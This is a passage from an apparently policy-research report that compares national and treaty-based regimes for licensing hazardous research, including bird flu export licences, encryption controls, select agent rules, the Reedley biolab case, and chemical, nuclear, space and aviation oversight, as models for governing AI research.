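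NIH had paid for the research, but the American government had no power to enforce the cuts. A meeting at the World Health Organization then favoured full publication, because the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. In March 2012 the American board reconsidered and recommended publishing a revised version, although a third of its members dissented on Fouchier's paper. The National Academies list the government's inability to withhold the material among the reasons for the change.

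The Dutch government also lacked any law on dangerous publications. According to a paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, requiring an export licence was the only legal means of preventing publication. An EU regulation of 2009 listed highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology to develop or produce them, so officials concluded that sending the manuscript to an American journal would be an export. They told Fouchier very late in the process. Publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

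Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. The government held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts, and on 27 April 2012 Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted the licence. Bleker's letter to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), mentions the American board's favourable advice. *Science* published the paper that June.

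Erasmus Medical Center still wanted to establish that no licence had been necessary. The government rejected its objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem. Fouchier's lawyer relied on two exemptions in the EU regulation, for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. The court rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the team had gone beyond known methods by identifying the particular genetic changes that mattered, and added that *Science* was unlikely to have wanted a paper that contained nothing new. It also considered an airborne virus a practical goal, and held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because the Netherlands could not then meet its duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

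The medical centre appealed, and in mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. The judges reasoned that Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so there had been nothing to sue about and the lower court should not have heard the case.

After four years the main legal question was still open. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), thought that scientists would have to keep asking for licences, and that anyone who wanted a ruling should go to court before applying. The government took a similar view, telling the Tweede Kamer in the 2015–16 session that researchers must check whether they need a licence before they publish. A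 new EU regulation replaced the old one in 2021 but kept both exemptions.

Export law was poorly suited to controlling these findings. It applied only after the team had made the virus, announced it and shown the manuscript to reviewers and advisers in two countries. Van der Bruggen noted that publishing in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers everywhere might see the article within minutes. A strict reading of the law could also cover e-mails and conference talks. The government could only approve or block the whole paper. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the full findings to named scientists. This would suit research that a few specialists urgently need, as long as none of them passes it on.

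### Encryption and the limits of export control

The closest historical parallel to a control on AI algorithms is the American attempt to control encryption, which mostly failed. Until the 1990s the United States listed encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to export a strong encryption program, or put it online where foreigners could download it, needed a State Department licence. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use these programs to hide their messages from American intelligence.

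Companies could usually export software with 40-bit keys, but these offered little protection. In 1995 a French researcher using idle computers took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. The rules also drew some strange distinctions. The State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code, but refused a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code.

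As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. He sued the government, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code was a form of speech and that the licence requirement unlawfully restrained it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, agreed in 1999, but limited its ruling to source code, which programmers can read, and not the machine instructions that a computer runs. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government changed the rules before any rehearing took place. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Mark and Scher conclude that the question remains unsettled.

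The commercial case for controlling encryption exports was weakening at the same time. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell it freely. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials.

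It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The lawsuits made the old rules risky to defend, but the foreign availability of strong encryption was probably the more basic problem, since the controls were hurting American companies without keeping it from anyone determined to get it. The controls did keep weak encryption in ordinary products for years. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could exploit this.

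AI is easier to control than encryption in one respect. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, whereas a new method for training the largest models is of limited use without a large cluster of chips.

### The argument for classifying AI research

Some advocates want to treat AI methods the way the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs. In the scheme Mark and Scher analyse, Congress would authorise an agency to classify dangerous AI research, including work at universities and companies, and publishing it would bring penalties similar to those for leaking other secrets. They think this would require a new statute. No agency has this power now, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance.

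The argument for such a scheme has four premises: officials can identify which findings are dangerous, they can stop disclosure in time, courts will allow them to do so, and no one in another country will publish the same findings.

Identifying the findings to control was fairly easy for nuclear weapons, because legislators could define them by the weapon they help to build. AI methods are much more general. The transformer came from a 2017 paper about machine translation, and an official reading it before publication would have had little reason to see a security problem. A born-secret rule would avoid the need to list methods in advance, but a student who found a cheaper way to train a model would have to guess whether sharing the idea was already illegal.

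Any list would also need constant revision. Mark and Scher estimate that an ordinary American regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days in public comment and another 90 days in a final review, or roughly seven months to a year in total, not counting the time to write it. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might apply. Whoever classifies the research could also start from what AI companies already treat as trade secrets, since the companies have to judge which methods would help a rival.

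The best example of stopping disclosure in time predates the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard kept several results out of journals, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Their programme might have gone differently if they had seen the American result. But Szilard was dealing with a small community that agreed to keep quiet, and most of its members feared the same enemy.

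AI researchers are far more numerous and can publish in minutes. Fouchier had described the bird flu result at a conference before any official intervened. Even vetted people leak secrets. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents in online chat rooms. A leak about AI might also do more damage than one about bombs, because many organisations already own enough computers to try a new training method, whereas someone who read Morland's article would still have needed plutonium.

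Even if secrecy eventually fails, it can give regulators time to act. The *Progressive* injunction delayed one article by about half a year, and a similar delay might be long enough for a treaty body to lower its compute thresholds.

### What American courts would allow

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such orders only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think that orders enforcing an AI classification scheme would face this test, at least for academic research. Commercial research might get somewhat less protection.

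The government persuaded Judge Warren in 1979 partly because everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, so a court might dismiss even an extinction risk as speculative. Better evidence that AI in general is dangerous would help the government but perhaps not enough, because the government would need to show what harm a particular paper would cause. A method that makes training cheaper leads to harm only after other people take several further steps.

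Controls on AI models are more likely to survive a court challenge than controls on papers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software, including files for printing untraceable guns, because of what the software does. A licensing scheme for AI models that restricts speech can still survive if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify each refusal. MIRI's draft sets no deadline for approving a training run, so it would need changes to meet those conditions.

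The government also has much more freedom to restrict the speech of people who have promised to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit writings for review. Congress could try to require similar agreements from staff at the leading AI companies, though these would not bind an independent researcher who made the same discovery.

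A treaty would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the limits in the Constitution. The United States might therefore promise other countries a ban on publication that its own courts would refuse to enforce.

### Publication in other countries

Even a perfectly enforced American law would achieve little if a foreign laboratory published the same method. According to the National Academies, a 2004 National Research Council report on biological research warned that limits adopted only in the United States would slow American research and provide little protection.

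The nuclear record is more encouraging, though it is hard to know how much secrecy contributed. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after Congress created Restricted Data. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is known to have one. The difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium probably explains more of this than secrecy does, since the basic physics has been public for decades.

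AI developers outside the United States already publish important methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published a detailed technical report on how it trained its V3 model. If the United States had classified the same techniques, American researchers would have been almost the only people unable to discuss them openly.

An international ban on publication, like the one in MIRI's draft, could deal with this objection better than any national law. But it would have to include every country with capable researchers, because if even one country outside the ban allows a paper online, everyone can read it.

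## Speed, cost and compliance in practice

The case for an international regime rests largely on what national ones have achieved. People who cite them as proof that research licensing is feasible are making four claims, usually without separating them:

1. Regulators can decide in time.
2. Useful research survives.
3. Most researchers comply.
4. Regulators find the serious violations.

A regime can meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth, because most of the scientists who fill in the forms are not the people the regime was designed to stop.

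### How long decisions take

The most regularly reported figures cover a fairly small step, the issuing of inspection reports. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports in 2025, in 19 business days on average, and 88 percent met the target of 30 business days. Every report was on time in each of the three previous years. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed the lapse in government funding between 1 October and 12 November 2025, and the other missed the target by one day. The target for notices of violations that need urgent correction is ten business days. The programme sent two of these notices in 2025, one after four days and one after eight.

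These figures measure how soon a laboratory hears back after a visit and don't include how long a scientist waits for approval. The funding lapse matters for approval too, because the law still requires it while most of the regulator's staff are at home. A long enough shutdown could therefore stop lawful research.

Scientists have to wait for vetting before they can work with select agents. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the institution's responsible official requests access for the person and obtains an identifying number from the Justice Department. The applicant then completes a form and two fingerprint cards, and an FBI group reviews the packet. In 2010, a researcher quoted in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported waiting six to nine months for access to a containment laboratory, compared with about a month in 1998. That is one person's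 experience, and the wait may include training and the institution's own checks.

The programme had a harder start. In autumn 2003, Perkel reported in *'Select agent' clearances delayed* that the agencies had completed only about half of their inspections as the November deadline for full compliance approached. The American Society for Microbiology asked for more time, and the government issued provisional approvals so existing work could continue. An AI regime would probably begin with a similar backlog, since the laboratories it had to license would already be running.

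British regulators are fairly quick with the licences themselves, judging by the HFEA's average of 60 working days after an inspection and the Home Office's target of 40 working days for an animal project. Nuclear licensing is much slower. Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a small research reactor cooled by molten salt. The NRC issued the construction permit 25 months later, in September 2024, and the university needs a separate licence to run the reactor.

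Whether these approval times are fast enough depends on the field. If the compute needed to train a given AI model falls threefold a year, it falls by a little over a fifth in 60 working days, so an approval would still mean roughly what it meant when the developer applied. In 25 months it falls by about 90 percent. A three-month wait might be tolerable before a large training run that a company plans well in advance. It would be unworkable for the small experiments that researchers run every day, which is another reason to approve whole programmes.

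### What the select agent rules did to research

The best-known study of the cost appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2010. Dias and colleagues counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules, and compared them with research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the results:

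| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Suppose that whatever made papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, more expensive also raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers by the same proportion. Dividing out that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

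Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The *Klebsiella* control should account for the salaries, since researchers in that field are paid salaries too, but it may not account for the rest. Research funding also grew after the anthrax letters, and a dollar spent on testing a vaccine in monkeys yields fewer papers than a dollar spent on basic bacteriology. Morse works at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules, so he is not neutral, but these objections are specific and hard to dismiss.

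The number of papers published in the field each year rose markedly, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered, but many soon left, a turnover that the study did not find among *Klebsiella* researchers. American scientists collaborated more with foreign colleagues on Ebola papers and less on anthrax papers. But the decline in anthrax collaboration was in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, the work the rules should have affected least.

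Useful research survived under these rules, helped by a great deal of public money. Nobody knows how the same rules would have affected a field whose funding stayed flat.

Researchers' accounts of the rules are mixed. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, over 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated. Surveys of people who work under a rule tend to miss those who gave up the work because of it. Some critics have suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them, but there is no count, and some of those collections may have been short of money anyway.

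Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, looked for these hidden losses by interviewing scientists, safety staff and public health officials. They heard of institutions that stopped select agent research because of the expense, cut back on visiting scientists, or lost projects while new staff waited for vetting. Some researchers moved to topics that needed no permission. The interviews cannot show how common any of this was, and Berger and colleagues say that hardly any quantitative data exist on such indirect effects. They also point out that the cost of a review system depends on every proposal it examines, including those it turns out not to cover. For restricted experiments, fewer than one in five of the proposals examined turned out to be covered.

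Registrations fell from over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012, by Morse's count, to 230 institutions and 8,902 people in 2024. The departures that Berger and colleagues heard about may explain some of the decline, as may changes to the list and mergers of registrations. The rules were also arguably intended to reduce the number of laboratories holding anthrax.

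The regulator has conceded that listing an organism holds research back. When APHIS removed the three species of *Brucella* from the list in December 2024, it said that "removing regulatory barriers will greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics" (APHIS, 2024). This statement supports the direction of the effect but not its size, because an agency announcing deregulation has a reason to talk up the benefits.

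*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023), a later study of laboratory safety rules, has a much stronger design. It followed 592 chemistry laboratories in the University of California system from 2004 to 2017. In December 2008 a research assistant at the Los Angeles campus suffered fatal burns in a chemistry laboratory, and the whole system responded with more inspections, stricter protocols and more training. The study compared "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals, with "dry" ones, which do theory and computing and for which the new rules mattered little. The wet laboratories published about 3 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heaviest users of dangerous compounds cut back on flammable compounds and on hazardous compounds that were new to them, though their research agendas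 did not seem to change overall.

This is good evidence that safety rules need not reduce output much. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because the chemists did not have to wait for a government's consent before an experiment. Select agent researchers complain about waiting and vetting, and existing studies measure that burden poorly.

### Compliance inside the system

Registered laboratories appear to follow the rules fairly well. Only two received urgent notices in 2025, and inspectors can spot a broken door or a missing record without relying on anyone's honesty. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one of the 88 reported losses, a fungus that disappeared during one of 3,412 shipments. The FBI concluded that it had been destroyed at a shipping company's facility.

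Reports of this kind rely on the laboratory to come forward, and Texas A&M did not. Berger and colleagues mention a researcher there, who was not approved to work with the bacterium that causes brucellosis, catching the disease in 2006 from contaminated equipment in an approved laboratory. The university told CDC about a year later, after an outside watchdog group had asked for its records.

### Samples that nobody had registered

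Compliance is much harder to measure among people who never registered. In the notice that proposed removing *Brucella* from the select agent list, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), APHIS counts at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that had "discovered" a select agent they were not registered to hold. Typically a scientist had left and nobody had taken over the samples. Some containers carried obsolete names for the organism, and others came from work that had ended decades before the rules existed.

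The holders themselves reported these discoveries, often on a form meant for thefts and losses. APHIS proposed a dedicated form and an explicit duty to report a discovery immediately. The final rule that December dealt only with removing organisms from the list, so it did not include that duty. Because holding the samples was already a violation, an honest finder could be penalized for reporting a vial that could have been destroyed without a trace.

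The most alarming discovery came in July 2014, when Food and Drug Administration staff found six vials labelled as smallpox virus on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They were clearing a cold storage room before a laboratory move. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s, and CDC later grew live virus from two of them. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus. Although NIH is about as well supervised as a research institution can be, the vials might still be there if the laboratory had not moved, because an inspector who checks samples against an inventory will not find one that was never listed.

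### The warehouse in Reedley

Those holders were known institutions that meant no harm. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, she found people in lab coats, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice inside. The committee frames the case around the party, but its account of the inspections draws largely on court filings, e-mails and interviews with local officials.

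Officials learned little more over the following months. The FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. CDC inspectors came in May 2023, after the local member of Congress intervened. They read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Many vials had coded labels or none. CDC tested none of them and reported "no evidence" of select agents.

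In July, workers clearing the building reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", a select agent. A local official e-mailed CDC about it one afternoon, but by the time CDC replied the next morning, the contents had been destroyed under a court order. No photograph of the label exists, and nobody can now determine whether the freezer held the virus. Newsweek reported that CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

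Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, was a fugitive from a Canadian court and lived under a false name. In May 2026 a federal court found him guilty of conspiracy, selling more than a million false Covid-19 tests and lying to regulators, but ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) notes that none of the convictions concerned the pathogens. His lawyers have asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 14 December as the sentencing date.

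Early in 2026, more than two years after Zhu's arrest, police searched a house he owned in Las Vegas. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* reports that the garage held over 1,200 samples, most of them too degraded by long storage at room temperature to identify. According to TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas*, Zhu's lawyer said Zhu was not involved in any laboratory there.

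Part of the problem in Reedley was that the federal select agent rules do not cover HIV or tuberculosis, so a private laboratory can hold them without registering. Canada's law requires a licence for both. A wider law would have given prosecutors a simpler charge, but it would not by itself have led anyone to inspect the warehouse. Zhu had previously run a similar laboratory in Fresno, which he left after a fire and the threat of eviction, and federal regulators seem not to have known about it either.

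CDC found that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens, and those suppliers could have noticed that something was wrong. The House committee observes that buying certain cold medicines requires photo identification, but buying most pathogens does not. In 1995, a supplier's suspicion exposed an Ohio man with white supremacist ties who had used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria. He phoned to complain about slow delivery, and his answers worried the staff. No law then prohibited the purchase, so he too was convicted of fraud. Congress ordered the first select agent rules the following year.

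### Why a low count is weak evidence

If *N* serious violations happen in a year and the regulator hears of each with probability *p*, it should expect to count *N* × *p* of them. A count of 10 could mean that 11 violations happened and the regulator missed one, or that 1,000 happened and it missed 990. The fall in suspected violations of the restricted experiment rule, from four referrals to none, is equally consistent with better behaviour and with worse detection.

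When detection depends on self-reporting, *p* also changes with the penalty. A heavier fine deters some people from breaking the rule and others from admitting that they broke it. Both effects lower the number of reported violations, so a regulator who sees that number fall after raising the fine cannot tell which effect caused the drop.

An independent search would help estimate how many unregistered holdings exist. Suppose inspectors searched a random sample of university freezers and found 20 unregistered agents, four of which the universities had already reported. Self-reporting would then be catching about one in five, and the 100 or so discoveries since 2003 would suggest roughly 500 such holdings. The American figures have no such check. The random audits in the July 2026 policy could provide one for federally funded research, but they could not have included Reedley, because auditors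 can only sample from places the government knows about.

Defenders of the select agent rules can reply that the outcome matters more than the count, and that nobody has repeated the anthrax attack in the 25 years since. This deserves some weight, but such attacks were rare before the rules too. The largest earlier one in the United States was in 1984, 17 years before the anthrax letters, when members of a religious group in Oregon put *Salmonella* on salad bars and made more than 700 people ill. Since 2001, people have also mailed ricin, a listed toxin that can be made from castor beans without access to a registered laboratory.

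The record therefore supports the claim about compliance for institutions already inside a system, but leaves the claim about detection mostly untested. Fissile material is the main exception, because weighing it can reveal a loss that nobody reported. AI research on a handful of chips would be harder to detect, like the contents of the forgotten freezers. A regulator might go years without a reported violation, and that would be little evidence of compliance.

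The main national regimes answer the six questions from the opening section as follows.

| Regime | What triggers it? | Who must ask? | Who decides? | How fast? | What does a refusal mean? | What escapes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research (US) | A reactor, or fissile material by weight | The institution, and each reactor operator | NRC | 25 months for one recent construction permit | The work is illegal, whoever pays | The Department of Energy's own reactors |
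| Select agents (US) | A listed agent, and some experiments with it | The institution, and each person with access | CDC or APHIS, after an FBI check | Six to nine months for access, by one account from 2010 | Possession or the experiment is illegal | Unlisted organisms and forgotten or hidden samples |
| Embryo research (UK) | Any live human embryo | The research centre, for each project | HFEA | 60 working days after inspection, on average | The research is a crime | Probably most embryo models grown from stem cells |
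| Animal research (Great Britain) | Likely pain or distress to a protected animal | The establishment, the project's leader and each researcher | Home Office | Target of 40 working days, or 55 if complex | The procedure is illegal | Most invertebrates |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research (US) | Any of seven outcomes | The lead scientist, through the institution | The funding agency, advised by a board | Target of 90 days for the board | No federal money | Work at institutions without federal life-science funds |
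| Deemed exports (US) | Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national | Whoever shares it | Commerce or State Department | A month or more for some licences | Sharing it is illegal | Published information and, under the Commerce rules, fundamental research |

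## Treaties that rely on national permits or review research directly

The regimes compared so far are all national. Governments seeking to control hazardous work across borders have rarely let an international body issue the licences. More often, a treaty requires each state to control such work on its territory, and an international organisation checks that it does. In a few fields, other countries or an international committee also review research plans before the work begins.

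### Chemical weapons agents for research

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets governments make small amounts of the agents, which are needed to test gas masks and antidotes properly. The strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of agents such as sarin, VX and ricin that have few peaceful uses. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows states to use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire at most one tonne in a year. Within that total, the limits depend on where the chemicals are made.

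| Place of production | Purpose | Limit | International checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's main facility | Any of the permitted purposes | The national cap of 1 tonne | Declaration and inspection |
| One additional facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
| Other facilities | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Laboratories | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | None |

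For the first three rows, the state must approve the facility and send a technical description of it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. The description of a new main facility is due 180 days before work starts, and the state and the OPCW must first agree on inspection procedures. Every year the state declares what each facility made and what it expects to make next.

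Inspectors then visit and can monitor the site with instruments. At the smaller facilities they check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", which takes some understanding of the research. But the state makes the final decision on a project. Under the treaty it must keep to the limits and accept inspections, and the OPCW cannot refuse an experiment that stays within those limits.

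The rules also restrict equipment. No reaction vessel at the main facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined capacity of all vessels above 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can check this without knowing what the chemists plan to do. MIRI's 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters works on the same principle, but better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, while chemists have no comparable way to shrink the vessel needed for a tonne of sarin.

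States carry out these duties through their own laws. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) requires permits for certain facilities, with special considerations for those that handle Schedule 1 chemicals. The government can attach conditions to a permit and vary it later.

The exemption for small laboratories covers dangerous quantities. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is in principle about 10,000 lethal doses. The negotiators accepted this because an army would need tonnes, and because inspecting every university chemistry department would have been impractical. A treaty aimed at terrorists might have set a lower limit.

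The list of chemicals has also been slow to change. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of Soviet nerve agent that Schedule 1 did not then include. The treaty already banned its use as a weapon, as it does for any toxic chemical, but a laboratory that made it did not have to declare it under the Schedule 1 rules. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that states added three families of chemicals and one single chemical in 2019, the first change to the list in the 22 years since the treaty took effect. A compute threshold would have to be revised much sooner to remain useful.

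If one state suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This is one of the strongest formal inspection powers in any arms treaty, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might reveal an intelligence source.

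### Declaring nuclear research

Counting chemicals or plutonium does not reveal research that uses neither. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a bomb while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's existing inspection agreement. The IAEA says the protocol is meant to give inspectors a much fuller picture of a state's nuclear programme and more assurance that nothing is undeclared.

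One of its provisions covers research that involves no nuclear material, such as tests of a centrifuge that has never held uranium. The version for members of the European nuclear community, *Additional Protocol*, requires each state to give a general description and the location of any such work that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that somebody does on its behalf. The duty applies to work "carried out anywhere", so a government cannot avoid it by paying a laboratory abroad. A fact sheet from NNSA (2020), the American nuclear security agency, specifies that the state's own authority makes the official submission to the IAEA, so scientists report to their government.

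This is the closest any major arms control treaty comes to an international register of research, but it has three limits that would matter for AI.

The model text requires less reporting of private research than of public research. A government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report research it neither funds nor controls, and only on a few sensitive subjects such as enriching uranium. This gap is tolerable for nuclear research because governments fund most of it. In AI, private companies do most of the leading research, so the weaker duty would apply to most of what a treaty needed to cover.

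The definition also leaves out theoretical and basic scientific research. It lists stages of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and covers work to develop them. Governments can apply this definition reasonably well because the fuel cycle is an industrial process with known steps. A comparable exclusion in EU export law led to years of litigation over one bird flu paper. In AI research, where a theoretical result can go into a training run within weeks, such an exclusion could leave out the work that matters most.

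The state only has to declare the research and does not need the IAEA's consent to begin or continue it. Inspectors can ask for access to a declared research site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, usually with 24 hours' notice. They also compare the state's declarations with scientific papers and satellite images. If they find a breach, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

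The IAEA's *Broader Information Broader Access Broader Conclusion* notes that states conclude the Additional Protocol voluntarily but that it becomes legally binding once in force. At the end of March 2023 it was in force in 141 states. Iran signed in 2003 without ratifying, applied the protocol provisionally under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA could not hold Iran to a protocol that had never entered into force there, so it lost much of its ability to monitor the Iranian programme that month.

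### Private companies in space

International law does not usually hold a state responsible for everything its citizens do, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes an exception for activities in space. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. Article VI, reproduced in United Nations (2002), was the compromise. Companies may operate in space, but their activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which bears international responsibility for them as it would for those of its own space agency. Under Article VII, a state is also liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site.

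The treaty does not create an agency to administer it. Each government decides how to authorise missions and which to refuse, and many have passed licensing laws to protect themselves from claims. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars three years later, about half of what Canada had asked for.

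Because nobody audits them, states can neglect parts of the duty. American agencies license launches, radio transmissions and pictures of the Earth, but for years no agency was clearly responsible for authorising anything else a company did in orbit. Companies can also get around a refusal in one country by launching from another. In December 2017 the American communications regulator refused a licence to Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because its satellites were so small that radar might not be able to track them. Swarm launched four of them on an Indian rocket the following month. The regulator later settled with the company for $900,000 but had no way to retrieve the satellites.

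Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty contains a simple form of prior review. If a state has reason to believe that an experiment planned by it or its nationals could cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' activities in space, it must consult them before the experiment. Other states may also request a consultation. However, the state planning the experiment judges whether the duty applies, and it is free to proceed after the consultation. In 2007, China did not consult anyone before destroying one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test that left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

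Article VI would be easy to copy into an AI treaty, and MIRI's draft already makes states responsible for the actions of everyone in their jurisdiction. Under this duty, a state cannot excuse itself by saying that a private company acted on its own, but the duty does not help other governments judge whether the state's supervision is any good.

### Audits of aviation regulators

In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control, and national regulators issue the licences. A regulator may depart from a standard, but its government must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. In a statement copied in Impactpool's *ICAO*, the agency says its standards "never supersede the primacy of national regulatory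 requirements".

Since 1999 ICAO has checked how well states do this job. According to ICAO, its auditors assess the government authority responsible for aviation and do not directly audit airlines or airports. They use a standard set of questions, 790 of them in the 2020 edition, about matters such as whether the law lets inspectors board an aircraft and whether the regulator follows up on the faults they find. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily:

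effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country because it has no aircraft industry, and auditors are satisfied on 600 of the remaining 750, the country scores 80 percent.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* puts the average score at 68.67 percent at the end of 2024, about six points higher than ten years earlier. States tend to score highest for having laws and lower for acting on them. In western and central Africa, they averaged 83 percent for their basic aviation law and 36 percent for resolving safety problems, a gap that auditors would have missed if they had only read statutes.

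ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". It means the state is letting the holder of a licence or approval operate without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO gives the details to all its members and marks the country with a red flag on its website. ICAO cannot close an airline or an airport, or take over the regulator.

Other governments impose the penalty. After ICAO flagged Thailand in 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded the country in its own assessment, which limited Thai airlines' flights to American airports. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017), the Thai regulator worked with British advisers for about a year and a half before ICAO removed the flag. The United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

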